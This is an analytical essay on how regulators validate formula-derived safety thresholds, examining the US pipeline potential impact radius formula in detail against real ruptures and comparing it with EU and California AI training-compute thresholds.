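# Validating Safety Thresholds That Regulators Derive from Formulas

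## What a formula-derived threshold is and what it means to validate one

Many safety rules take effect at a threshold, such as a particular speed, dose or distance. Regulators can take some thresholds directly from records of past harm. A threshold is formula-derived if a formula produces the cut-off itself, or if the law fixes the cut-off and someone must use a formula to calculate which side of it a case falls on. Validating such a threshold means testing whether it separates dangerous cases from less dangerous ones well enough for its legal purpose, using evidence that played no part in setting it.

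US rules for gas transmission pipelines, the high-pressure lines that carry natural gas over long distances, contain a formula that produces the cut-off. When such a line ruptures and the gas ignites, the fire can destroy houses hundreds of feet away. The Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR 192.903* (2010) defines a potential impact radius (PIR), the distance within which a failure "could have significant impact on people or property", as

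r = 0.69 × √(p × d²)

where r is in feet, p is the maximum allowable operating pressure in pounds per square inch (psi) and d is the pipe's diameter in inches. A 30-inch pipe at 900 psi has a PIR of 621 feet. Where a failure could harm many people inside that circle, the stretch of pipe becomes a high consequence area (HCA), and the operator must follow stricter inspection rules.

AI laws set a fixed threshold, and the calculation then shows whether a model exceeds it. The threshold applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places duties on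 developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The simplest way to calculate a model's training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Some 53,000 of these chips running at that speed for a week would therefore reach the EU threshold, and ten times as many would reach California's.

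### The relationship, the constants and the cut-off

A formula-derived threshold has three parts: an assumed relationship between the measured quantity and the harm, the constants in that relationship, and a chosen cut-off. The pipeline rule's formula, for example, comes from *A Model for Sizing High Consequence Areas Associated with Natural Gas Pipelines* (Stephens, 2000), a report for the Gas Research Institute. The relationship is the physics of how gas escapes from a broken pipe and how heat from a fire weakens with distance. One of the constants is the rate at which the fire is assumed to burn gas, a steady third of the initial escape rate. The cut-off is a heat intensity of 5,000 Btu per hour per square foot, at which Stephens estimated that a person exposed for 30 seconds has about a 1% chance of dying.

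Engineers can test the relationship and the constants. They can burst a pipe on a test site, light the gas, and measure the heat at various distances. They can also measure what a given heat does to skin or timber. But they can't establish by measurement that a 1% chance of death is the right place to draw the line. The same report puts the onset of burn injury, for the same exposure time, at 1,600 to 2,000 Btu per hour per square foot. Heat intensity in the model falls with the square of distance, so a regulator who wanted to cover burns as well as deaths would draw a circle of roughly 980 to 1,100 feet around the 30-inch pipe instead of 621. People who agree on all the physical facts could still prefer different circles. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the choices behind any statement of acceptable risk as normative trade-offs about how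 to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and what to do about uncertainty in both.

The compute thresholds divide into the same parts, though less cleanly. The assumed relationship is that more training compute yields more capable models, which are more dangerous. The constants are mostly counting conventions. One is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. Another is which training to count. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick notes, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. The cut-off is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and neither figure has an equivalent of the pipeline rule's 1%.

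### Verification, calibration and validation

Modellers use "verification", "calibration" and "validation" inconsistently, and some writers have swapped their meanings. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, surveyed two decades of argument among ecologists and found little agreement except that a model's purpose should be clear. His own definitions are serviceable: verification is checking that a calculation does what it was meant to do, calibration is adjusting the constants until the formula agrees with known cases, and validation is showing that the formula is accurate enough for its intended use, by a stated standard. The older textbook definition of validation, which the National Academies' *Model Evaluation* recounts, adds that the test should use a second, independent set of data.

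Suppose engineers guess that the reach of a pipeline fire is proportional to the pipe's diameter. They have records of three fires:

- a 10-inch pipe that burned out to 190 feet,
- a 20-inch pipe, 400 feet,
- a 30-inch pipe, 630 feet.

These give 19, 20 and 21 feet per inch, so they calibrate the formula by setting the constant at 20. They then verify the calculation by checking that their spreadsheet returns 480 feet for a 24-inch pipe and that nobody has entered a diameter in centimetres. This verification would succeed even if the formula were wrong.

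To validate the formula, the engineers need a standard and some fires they did not use to calibrate it. Suppose the standard is that no fire may reach more than 10% beyond the predicted distance. A fire from a 16-inch pipe reaches 340 feet against a prediction of 320, which passes. A fire from a 36-inch pipe reaches 980 feet against a prediction of 720, which fails. The engineers might raise the constant to 27, and all five fires would then meet the standard. But that would be a second calibration, and they would have no unused fires left to test the new constant. Or they could keep the constant at 20 and restrict the formula to pipes of 30 inches or less. Rykiel calls this step qualification, which means finding the range of cases in which a formula may properly be used.

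### Can anyone validate a model of the real world?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that no comparison of this kind can show a model of a natural system to be true. Several of their examples come from models for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, where the public had an interest in what "validated" meant.

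They start by distinguishing closed systems from open ones. In a closed system, such as a proof in symbolic logic, every component is known and fixed, so a conclusion can be certain. Groundwater under a mountain is an open system. Nobody has measured the permeability of all the rock, and the existing measurements rest on further assumptions. If the model's prediction fails, the modeller often cannot tell whether the main idea or a side assumption is wrong. A correct prediction leaves the modeller in a way worse off, because a quite different model might have given the same output, or two errors might have cancelled. Concluding from a correct prediction that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They give the example of a person who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains, but who may also be home revising it in fine weather.

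Correct predictions can confirm a model, more strongly as they grow in number and variety, but only to a degree. Oreskes and colleagues were also sceptical of the two-dataset method, because modellers nearly always retune after the second comparison, as the engineers above did when they changed the constant to 27. A model that fits past data may not fit future data either. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers checked old model forecasts, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

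A model does not have to be true for a regulator to use it. For Rykiel, validation means only that a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified requirements. The modeller has to state the purpose, criteria and context before testing begins. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, point out that engineers routinely use Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly false, and get valid predictions wherever its errors are too small to matter. The National Academies likewise treat a regulatory model as a tool for a task, although they prefer the word "evaluation" because "validation" leads people to expect the model to pass.

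Rykiel accepts the logical point and cites Oreskes and colleagues for it, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The main question is whether fitness for purpose is a demanding enough standard. The Yucca Mountain modellers had said that their model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues reply in a note that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Their objection applies more strongly to thresholds than to groundwater models, because a threshold is itself the regulation. A developer can count FLOP perfectly without anyone learning whether 10²⁵ is a sensible threshold.

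The reply works only if the regulator states the purpose in terms of harm (for instance, that the circle should contain nearly all deaths from ruptures) and fixes the standard for passing before seeing the results. Under those conditions, fitness for purpose seems the right test, because insisting on proof would disqualify every threshold, including good ones.

### Limits, triggers and two kinds of error

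How accurate a threshold must be depends on what happens to a case that crosses it. A limit marks the point beyond which people expect harm, or more risk of harm than they will accept. Koessler and colleagues give two examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

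A trigger marks the point at which scrutiny starts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the systemic risks it creates, though nobody thinks harm begins at exactly that number. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work the same way, as an easily applied first filter that leads to notification and testing. Better but more demanding measures would then determine which safeguards a model needs. In general, they think that the cruder the measure, the lighter and less final its consequences should be.

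The PIR is a trigger too, though its legal definition resembles a limit. In *The Potential Impact Radius Formula*, a presentation at a public meeting of the federal pipeline regulator, Stephens (2022) called the formula fit for "general purpose consequence screening" and warned that it does not give a distance beyond which people are safe.

Thresholds go wrong in two ways. A missed case is a dangerous one that falls on the unregulated side, and a false alarm is a harmless one that falls on the regulated side. Here are invented figures for 1,000 cases in which the regulator somehow knows the truth:

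| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 36 (caught) | 4 (missed cases) | 40 |
| Not dangerous | 144 (false alarms) | 816 (rightly left alone) | 960 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

This threshold misses 10% of the dangerous cases and flags 15% of the harmless ones. It classifies 85% of all cases correctly, but a rule that flagged nothing would classify 96% correctly, because 96% of cases are harmless. Overall accuracy can therefore hide missed dangerous cases, so the two error rates have to be read separately.

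If the threshold is a limit, the regulator has forbidden 144 harmless activities in order to stop 36 dangerous ones. If it is a trigger, the regulator has ordered 144 unnecessary inspections, which may be acceptable. A trigger can tolerate more error mainly because a second, better test follows and clears the false alarms. But nobody applies that test to the four missed cases, and they stay undetected as long as inspectors look only at cases above the threshold.

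Regulators therefore need another way to catch the cases a trigger misses. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute. To address false alarms, providers may contest the presumption of systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). California relies more on revision, requiring its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, the National Law Review reports. Regulators can also move the cut-off. A lower one might catch 39 of the 40 dangerous cases but produce 300 false alarms, and deciding whether to accept that trade-off again requires a judgement about acceptable harm.

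### What a governing relationship adds

The 36-inch pipe in the earlier example lay outside the 10-to-30-inch range used to set the constant, and the first three fires gave no sign that the formula would fail there. If the engineers had started from the physics of gas flow and radiant heat, they would have included pressure as well as diameter. If the first three pipes all ran at 840 psi and the 36-inch pipe at 1,550 psi, a formula of the same form as the PIR gives 600 feet for the 30-inch pipe and about 980 feet for the 36-inch pipe. Three fires at a single pressure could not have revealed the effect of pressure, but the engineers could have derived it from the physics.

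Physics of this sort is a governing relationship: a known and stable law linking the measured quantity to the harm. It justifies applying a formula beyond the cases observed, but it does not validate the formula's constants or cut-off. Oliver and colleagues argue that predictions of things nobody has yet measured can be justified largely because the models rest on highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. They add that this theory is always combined with cruder empirical pieces, which modellers must not use outside the range in which they calibrated and tested them. In the pipeline formula, the thinning of heat with distance is solid theory, while the fraction of the fire's energy that leaves as radiant heat is an empirical piece.

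Compute thresholds have nothing comparable. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and they consider all three links imperfect. The first rests on "scaling laws", which are regularities that researchers have observed in past training runs and that may not persist. The last depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. A recital of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

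The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction in its 2023 guidance on judging the credibility of computer models in medical-device submissions. The guidance covers physics-based and mechanistic models but excludes standalone AI models, according to the FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*.

A threshold without a governing relationship can still pass validation. Rykiel observes that a model can predict well without having the mechanism right, and a purely empirical cut-off may sort cases well within the observed range. But nothing justifies relying on it outside that range. This is a problem for AI because nobody has yet built the model that the rules most need to catch.

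### Kinds of evidence

The National Academies list a dozen elements of model evaluation, from peer review to test cases. For thresholds, the evidence comes down to these kinds:

- The derivation itself. Reviewers can read a formula line by line and ask whether the science is sound and what its authors left out.
- Field data, meaning records of what happened in real operation, such as accident reports or incidents with deployed AI systems. They come closest to the harm, but investigators may not have recorded the quantity in question. Stephens notes that the burned area is often the only available check on the PIR, which was never meant to mark the burned area.
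- Controlled tests, such as deliberate pipeline fires or structured evaluations of what an AI model can do.
- Comparison with a more detailed simulation. Agreement is reassuring, but both models may share a mistake.
- Back-testing, in which analysts apply a threshold to past cases and fill in a table like the one above.
- Sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the threshold moves when a constant changes. The PIR is fairly forgiving here: because of a square root in the formula, a 20% error in the fire's estimated heat output shifts the radius by only about 10%.
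- Outside audit. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks that a firm follows a rule or its own policy. In a validity audit, the outsider checks whether the threshold in that rule or policy is sound, and a firm can pass the compliance audit every year without anyone having attempted the other.

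## Taking the pipeline formula apart

The PIR formula takes only two inputs, pressure and diameter. The constant 0.69 accounts for everything else about the fire. Stephens derived it from about ten other numbers, some of them properties of methane that anyone can look up and others judgements about fires and people. The easiest way to tell the two kinds apart is to follow one pipe through the calculation.

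A pipe suitable as an example ruptured near Danville, Kentucky, in August 2019, and the fire killed one person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later disputed most of the assumptions behind the formula. According to its report, *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2022), the pipe was 30 inches across and had a maximum allowable pressure of 936 psi.

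### From a broken pipe to a circle

Stephens starts from a worst case he considers credible, in which the pipe breaks clean across, gas pours from both open ends into a crater, and the gas ignites almost at once. He leaves out the blast and any flying debris.

Gas escaping from a high-pressure pipe cannot pass through the opening faster than the speed of sound. A standard equation for this "choked" flow gives the initial release from one end, in kilograms per second:

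Q = C × (πd²/4) × p × φ / a

Here πd²/4 is the area of the opening, p is the pressure, and a is the speed of sound in the gas, about 442 metres per second for methane at 59°F. The flow factor φ depends on how the gas expands and is about 0.76 for methane. C is the discharge coefficient, set at 0.62 because a stream of gas narrows as it leaves a hole. For the Danville pipe, Q is about 3,150 kg per second from one end, or 6,300 from both.

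That rate lasts only a moment, because the pressure near the break collapses and gas from farther away has to travel down the pipe against friction. Stephens replaces the falling flow with a steady one by multiplying the initial rate by a decay factor of 0.33, which gives about 2,080 kg per second. He considered factors from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable for typical pipelines, and chose one slightly more cautious than the 0.25 in an earlier British study.

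Burning a kilogram of methane releases 50,000 kilojoules, so the fire produces about 104 million kilowatts. The formula then multiplies this by an emissivity factor of 0.2 and an efficiency factor of 0.35 to get the heat that reaches people as radiation, which is 7% of the total, or 7.3 million kilowatts.

Stephens then treats the whole flame as a single point on the ground, radiating equally in all directions. At distance r the heat has spread over a sphere of area 4πr², so the heat intensity is

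I = 0.35 × 0.2 × (steady flow) × (heat of combustion) / 4πr²

The last step is to set I to the chosen threshold of 5,000 Btu per hour per square foot (15.8 kilowatts per square metre) and solve for r, which gives 192 metres (629 feet).

With all the constants collected and converted to US units, the same calculation for any pipe is

r = √(2,348 × p × d² / I)

At 5,000 Btu this becomes r = 0.685 × √(p × d²). The federal rule rounds 0.685 up to 0.69, which makes the Danville radius 633 feet. Doubling the diameter doubles the radius, while doubling the pressure increases it by 41%.

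### Thirty seconds to shelter

Stephens chose the heat threshold by imagining someone who is outdoors when the pipe fails. This person takes up to 5 seconds to assess the situation, then runs at 2.5 metres per second and finds shelter within 200 feet. A person running at that speed covers 205 feet in 25 seconds, so the exposure lasts 30 seconds including the time to react.

He uses a published dose equation to turn an exposure into a chance of death: t × I^1.33 = L, with t in seconds and I in kilowatts per square metre. L is 1,060 for a 1% chance of death and 2,300 for a 50% chance. At 5,000 Btu, a person reaches the 1% level after 27 seconds and the 50% level after 59. Burn injuries begin after about 8 seconds.

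The report gives the running speed as 5 mph, with 2.5 metres per second in brackets, but 2.5 metres per second is 5.6 mph. At a true 5 mph the exposure would last about 32 seconds, so the error hardly matters. It was still in the slides Stephens presented in 2022, although the NTSB had already used the correct figure in a footnote.

The assumed running speed matters far more. Someone moving at 1 metre per second, a slow walk, needs about 65 seconds to pause and cover the same distance. According to the dose equation, that person is more likely than not to die if they start at the edge of the circle. Limiting their risk of death to 1% would require a threshold of about 2,600 Btu and a radius of about 870 feet.

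A separate equation for wood covers buildings. At 5,000 Btu, wood catches fire after about 19 minutes if a flame is nearby, and otherwise does not catch fire. Since a pipeline fire weakens as it burns, Stephens concluded that a wooden house at this distance would protect the people inside indefinitely.

Haklar (1997), in *Analysis of safe separation distances from natural gas transmission pipelines*, had already modelled the fire as a point source, but drew charts for four heat levels from 3,962 to 9,985 Btu rather than choosing a single threshold. In Stephens's formula, the lowest level would give the Danville circle a radius of 706 feet, and the highest would give it a radius of 445 feet.

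### Changing one constant at a time

The table starts from the unrounded Danville radius of 629 feet and changes one number in each row.

| Constant | Stephens's value | Changed to | Radius (feet) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat threshold (Btu/hr-ft²) | 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,150 |
| Heat threshold (Btu/hr-ft²) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 445 |
| Decay factor | 0.33 | 0.2 | 490 |
| Decay factor | 0.33 | 0.5 | 770 |
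| Decay factor | 0.33 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Efficiency factor | 0.35 | 1 | 1,060 |
| Discharge coefficient | 0.62 | 1 | 800 |
| Emissivity factor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 770 |
| Gas temperature | 59°F | 115°F | 613 |

An emissivity of 0.3 is more plausible than a decay factor of 1, because it is within the range that researchers have measured for ordinary gas flares. A decay factor of 1 would mean that the pipe kept releasing gas at its initial rate, which is roughly true of a huge underground store but not of a pipe.

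The effects of changing several inputs also multiply. A decay factor of 1 combined with a threshold of 1,500 Btu gives a radius of about 2,000 feet. Choosing the cautious end of every range would produce a circle several times the size of the legal one, even though no single assumption would look extreme.

### The changing explanation of 0.35

In 2000 Stephens called the 0.35 a combustion efficiency factor and said it accounted for gas that does not burn completely. He took the value, along with the fire model, from a 1988 World Bank manual on industrial hazards and gave no calculation to support it.

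Five years later the federal pipeline regulator wanted versions of the formula for hydrogen and other gases, and Stephens wrote an appendix on the fire constants. In the Office of Pipeline Safety's *Potential Impact Radius Formulae for Flammable Gases Other Than Natural Gas* (2005), the factor no longer has anything to do with unburned gas. It combines three other corrections, for which Stephens later gave these rounded values:

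- 0.75, because a flame fed by gas at the speed of sound radiates a smaller share of its energy than an ordinary flare does;
- 0.7, because the air absorbs some of the heat;
- 0.65, because the flame is tall and partly opaque, so people on the ground receive less heat than a point source at ground level would give them.

The product is 0.34.

Absorption by the air was part of the reason for the emissivity factor of 0.2 in 2000 and part of the efficiency factor in 2005, yet neither number changed. The 2005 account also removes an apparent safety margin. The 2000 report describes the ground-level point source as a simplification that generally overstates the heat, but on the 2005 account, the efficiency factor is there to remove that overstatement.

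The later justification still has some merit. The corrections for flame speed and flame shape draw on large flare tests published in 1987, long before anyone needed to defend the pipeline formula. If realistic corrections had a product of 0.1 or 0.9, the formula would have been hard to justify.

But Stephens already knew the number he was trying to explain, and he could have chosen other values for the corrections. The flare tests showed fast flames radiating at least 25% to 50% less than slow ones, and he used 25%. Losses to the air typically run from 10% to 40%. Across those two ranges, the product varies from about 0.20 to 0.44, and the Danville radius from 470 to 700 feet. The appendix presents the calculation as a validation of the factor. However, the calculation uses no measured heat or distance from a pipeline fire, so it can show that 0.35 is reasonable but not that it is correct.

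The match also depends on averaging over different pipes. Stephens calculated values for five combinations of diameter and pressure, ranging from 0.197 for a 6-inch pipe to 0.399 for a 42-inch one, with a mean of 0.34. Leaving out the smallest pipe raises the mean to 0.375. For a pipe like Danville's, the method gives a value of about 0.39 and a radius of roughly 660 feet.

Air absorbs the heat of a hydrogen flame so quickly that the main danger may be touching the flame, and the three corrections no longer apply. The engineers still kept 0.35 for hydrogen, this time because it made the circle roughly as wide as a jet of flame might be long.

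Other engineers had trouble understanding the factor. In a 2012 draft study, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, complained that the 2000 report did not explain it. The laboratory replaced the factor with a correction for absorption alone. Stephens objected on behalf of his employer, the engineering firm C-FER, in *Comments on Draft Valve Study* (2012). He argued that the replacement ignored jet speed, flame opacity and flame height, and that it enlarged the circle about 1.5 times.

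In *Development of Wellhead Safety Zone Criteria for Underground Gas Storage Facilities*, Sulfredge and Rose (2018), also at Oak Ridge, still interpreted 0.35 as the fraction of gas that burns. They adapted the formula to gas-storage wells by halving the flow, since a well has only one open end, and dropping the decay factor, since a large store empties over days. The adapted formula gave a radius smaller than the 840-foot burn radius of a fire at Moss Bluff, Texas, so they raised the efficiency factor to 0.46 to match it, then rounded up to 0.50. The constant labelled "burn efficiency" is therefore calibrated to a single fire and includes whatever made that fire reach 840 feet, including any spread through grass or buildings.

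### The NTSB's objections and Stephens's replies

The NTSB concluded that the formula's assumptions conflict with recent ruptures and with what people can do in a fire, and it recommended a new calculation. Stephens replied in his 2022 presentation.

The NTSB first objected to how the formula models the flow of gas. It argued that the flow equation and its coefficient describe a restricted release, whereas the Danville rupture threw out a 33-foot length of pipe and left the ends open. It also thought that a decay factor of 0.33 suited the middle or end of a release, although the worst injuries usually happen at the beginning.

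Stephens addressed both points with one comparison. He plotted his steady flow against a model from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The model includes friction along the pipe but no restriction at its ends. His steady flow roughly equals the modelled flow 30 seconds after the rupture for large pipes, and exceeds it for smaller ones.

This reply supports the NTSB's case, at least for large pipes. The flow falls continuously, so a rate reached only at 30 seconds is lower than the real rate at every earlier moment. If the gas ignites at once, a person running for shelter is exposed throughout the run to a stronger fire than the formula assumes. Stephens had a better defence in his original report, where he pointed out that a fire takes several seconds to establish itself and that ignition may typically come a minute or two after the rupture. That would make the formula cautious in many real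 accidents, but not when the gas ignites almost immediately, which is the case the formula is meant to represent.

The size of the shortfall depends on the pipe. In the 2005 report, 0.33 corresponds to the flow after ten seconds from a 22-inch pipe, the assumed average for the US network. Over 30 seconds, a constant flow at that rate releases a total within 3% of the TNO equation's prediction. For a 30-inch pipe, the same equation gives an average of about 0.38, and a Danville radius of 670 feet. The efficiency factor is also too low for a pipe of this size, and correcting both constants gives about 710 feet. Both constants suit an average pipe, so large pipes get a circle that is somewhat too small even under the model's own assumptions.

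The NTSB had the direction of the temperature effect wrong. Stephens assumed a gas temperature of 59°F, but gas was leaving the compressor station upstream of the rupture at 115°F, and the NTSB noted that gas flows faster when it is hotter. Hotter gas is also less dense, though, and the size of the fire depends on the mass of gas that burns. In Stephens's equation, mass flow is inversely proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, so using 115°F shortens the radius by about 16 feet. Stephens did not make this argument himself. In his slides, he says only that the TNO model accounts for temperature.

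The flame at Danville also leaned heavily to the east, along the line of the pipe, and the heat reached farther in that direction. Stephens answered that jets from the two pipe ends normally collide, and that the crater walls turn them upward. When the ends are out of line, two separate jets can form, and the danger zone becomes an ellipse with about the same area as the circle, but usually longer and narrower. He added that the rules already extend each HCA by one radius at either end, which covers much of the extra length. That is a fair point where an HCA exists, but Danville had none to extend, because only seven homes stood inside the circle and the rule required 20.

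The NTSB also compared the 5,000 Btu threshold with guidance from the American Petroleum Institute, which recommends no more than 1,500 Btu where workers in suitable clothing may be exposed for two to three minutes. The NTSB treated the lower figure as the most that people can survive. By Stephens's dose equation, however, a person at 1,500 Btu takes about 134 seconds to reach a 1% chance of death. Thirty seconds at 5,000 Btu is therefore about as dangerous as a little over two minutes at 1,500, and much of the disagreement over heat is about how long people stay exposed.

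The NTSB has the stronger case here. People may be asleep, may not realise what is happening, or may have to help others out of the house. The couple a sheriff's deputy rescued at Danville were elderly and had limited mobility. The NTSB also cited a 2008 engineering study which found that more than half of people aged 60 to 80 would probably die under the formula's assumptions. Stephens replied that a British pipeline code uses the same running speed and assumes shelter within 50 to 75 metres. That shows other engineers have made the same assumption, but it isn't evidence of how quickly people escape when a pipe explodes at 1:23 a.m., as this one did.

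He also repeated that the circle marks only the area where death is a significant possibility and wooden houses could be destroyed, not a safe distance.

### Errors that cancel

Most of the disputed constants affect the radius only through the product of the decay factor, discharge coefficient, efficiency factor and emissivity, divided by the heat threshold. Doubling one factor in the product and halving another would leave every pipeline's radius unchanged. So a formula can give good distances with several wrong constants if their errors offset each other.

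The Office of Pipeline Safety report warns that if two constants are wrong in opposite directions, correcting only one makes the formula less accurate. The 710-foot figure carries this risk. It comes from refining two constants and leaving the rest unchanged, including the assumption of near-immediate ignition, which probably makes the circle too large for many fires. It may be a worse estimate of the hazard at Danville than 633 feet, even though each change is an improvement by itself.

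A careful reader can still learn from the derivation which assumptions matter most, which way an error pushes the radius, and what the model omits. *Potential Impact Radius*, a presentation by an NTSB investigator (Lyons, 2022), lists a shock wave, a flash fire and a fireball alongside the jet fire in the first phase of a rupture. Stephens represents all the heat by one steady fire and hopes that overstating its strength will cover the fireball. Only measurements can show whether it does, but a measured distance tests the constants only in combination.

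## Comparing the pipeline formula with accidents

Nobody measures the heat while a ruptured pipeline burns. Investigators arrive later and record how much ground burned, which buildings caught fire and where people died or were injured, so comparisons between the formula and real accidents have to rely on those records. Stephens made one comparison before regulators adopted the formula, and the NTSB and the pipeline regulator have since made others.

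### Twelve ruptures from 1969 to 1995

Stephens ended his 2000 report with a table of twelve ruptures, nine from NTSB reports and three from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. The pipes were 12.75 to 42 inches in diameter and operated at 497 to 1,207 psi. He had taken the formula's constants from handbooks and earlier studies, so these accidents were an independent test, although he did not say in advance what result would count as a failure.

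He compared the calculated radius with the radius of a circle that has the same area as the burnt ground. He also compared it with the burn's offset, which is the farthest the fire reached at right angles to the pipe, and with the offsets of the farthest injury and the farthest death.

The formula's circle covered more ground than the fire in every case, and its radius was much larger than the offset of any injury or death. The radius also exceeded the burn's offset, with what Stephens called a "sole exception" near Lancaster, Kentucky, in 1986, where the fire reached 700 feet to the side and the calculated radius was about 650 feet. Stephens concluded that the formula was reasonable and somewhat conservative, meaning that its circle tends to be too large.

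A second exception in his table is a 1969 fire near Houston, which burned 300 feet to one side of a 14-inch pipe. The formula gives about 270 feet. The excess is small, and the formula describes a fire that starts almost immediately, whereas this gas had been escaping for eight to ten minutes before it exploded.

Stephens thought the formula looked conservative mainly because many of the fires had ignited late. His own notes give little support for this, since they list eight of the twelve fires as igniting soon after the rupture or within seconds, and only two as taking a minute or more.

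The test was also one-sided. A formula that gave every pipe a radius of one mile would have passed it without a single exception.

### Measuring from the rupture

An offset excludes distance along the pipe. A house 900 feet down the line and 100 feet to the side has an offset of 100 feet, although it stands 906 feet from the rupture. The difference matters when jets from the broken ends point along the pipe and leave a long, narrow burn. Near Jackson, Louisiana, in 1984, the fire burned a strip 1,450 feet long and 360 feet wide. It reached 950 feet from the rupture but only 180 feet from the line of the pipe.

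The table below recalculates each of Stephens's rows with the legal constant of 0.69 and adds the straight-line distance from the rupture where his notes give one. All distances are in feet, and "over" marks a figure larger than the calculated radius.

| Rupture | Pipe | Calculated radius | Radius of equal burnt area | Burn offset | Distance from rupture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Houston, 1969 | 14 in, 789 psi | 271 | 188 | 300 (over) | 300 (over) |
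| Bealeton, 1974 | 30 in, 718 psi | 555 | 299 | – | – |
| Farmington, 1974 | 12.75 in, 497 psi | 196 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Cartwright, 1976 | 20 in, 770 psi | 383 | 204 | – | – |
| Hudson, 1982 | 20 in, 820 psi | 395 | – | – | – |
| Jackson, 1984 | 30 in, 1,016 psi | 660 | 408 | 180 | 950 (over) |
| Beaumont, 1985 | 30 in, 990 psi | 651 | 334 | 350 | 500 |
| Lancaster, 1986 | 30 in, 987 psi | 650 | 535 | 700 (over) | 800 (over) |
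| Edison, 1994 | 36 in, 970 psi | 774 | 633 | 720 | 960 (over) |
| Maple Creek, 1994 | 42 in, 1,207 psi | 1,007 | 540 | – | – |
| Latchford, 1994 | 36 in, 1,000 psi | 786 | 404 | – | – |
| Rapid City, 1995 | 42 in, 880 psi | 860 | 820 | – | – |

The formula does not fall short in any of the eleven cases when judged by burnt area. It falls short in two of six when judged by offset, and in four of six when judged by distance from the rupture. The largest shortfall is at Jackson, where the fire went 44% beyond the calculated radius. The result for Bealeton is unclear because Stephens recorded a burn of 700 by 400 feet without saying where in it the pipe broke. If the break was in the middle, the whole burn lies within the calculated radius, but if it was near one end, the fire reached well beyond it.

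The finding about injuries also depends on how distance is measured. The Jackson fire injured 23 people up to 800 feet from the rupture. Stephens recorded them as within 180 feet, the farthest any of them was from the nearest point on the pipe.

Even the burnt area depends on how it is defined. For Rapid City, Manitoba, Stephens used the 48.5 acres of burnt ground, which only just fit inside the calculated circle. His notes also give a "heat-affected" area of 198 acres, equal to a circle with a radius of about 1,660 feet, nearly twice the calculated radius. A second pipe beside the first ruptured 52 minutes later and added to the damage, so neither figure measures the damage from one pipe alone.

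Which measure is fairest depends on the circle's purpose. To find HCAs, an operator slides the circle along the pipe and looks for any position where it contains 20 homes. The Jackson circle would be 1,320 feet across, so moving its centre slightly along the pipe would cover most of the 1,450-foot burn. A long, narrow fire is therefore weak evidence against using the formula to find HCAs. But Lyons also lists emergency planning as a use of the radius, and firefighters looking for survivors need to know how far from the rupture people may be hurt. The legal definition also describes a circle around the point of failure, so straight-line distance is the more natural test of the rule as written.

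A useful formula should also give larger circles to pipes that cause larger fires. In the eleven rows with a burnt area, the calculated radius and the radius of the burnt area have a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. That is a good result for such a simple formula, but the pipe's diameter alone correlates about as well, at 0.86. These accidents add no evidence that pressure belongs in the formula, and the reason for including it is still the physics of gas flow.

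### The NTSB's four cases

In its Danville report, the NTSB measured distances from the rupture and found damage or deaths outside the formula's circle in that accident and three earlier ones.

| Accident | Radius given by the NTSB (feet) | Harm beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsbad, New Mexico, 2000 | 598 | 12 campers killed about 675 feet away |
| San Bruno, California, 2010 | 414 | Homes damaged up to 600 feet away |
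| Sissonville, West Virginia, 2012 | 567 | Heat damage up to 610 feet away |
| Danville, Kentucky, 2019 | 633 | A body found 640 feet away, homes damaged up to 1,100 feet away |

Stephens answered each case in his 2022 presentation.

He said that the accident report on Carlsbad left the circumstances unclear. He suggested that the campers may have been asleep in the open and that a slow reaction would have lengthened their exposure. His own equations support this explanation. The pipe was running at 675 psi, below its legal maximum, and at that pressure the formula predicts about 3,200 Btu at the campsite. A person who stayed there would have an even chance of dying in a little under two minutes and would almost certainly die in under three. So the twelve deaths do not show that the formula's heat prediction is wrong.

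The deaths do show how much the formula depends on people running. Soraghan (2023), in *Gas pipelines explode. How far away is enough to survive?*, reports that the dead were one extended family and included six-month-old twins. He also quotes Stephens telling a panel about a person at the edge of the circle: "You're gonna run. You're just likely to survive."

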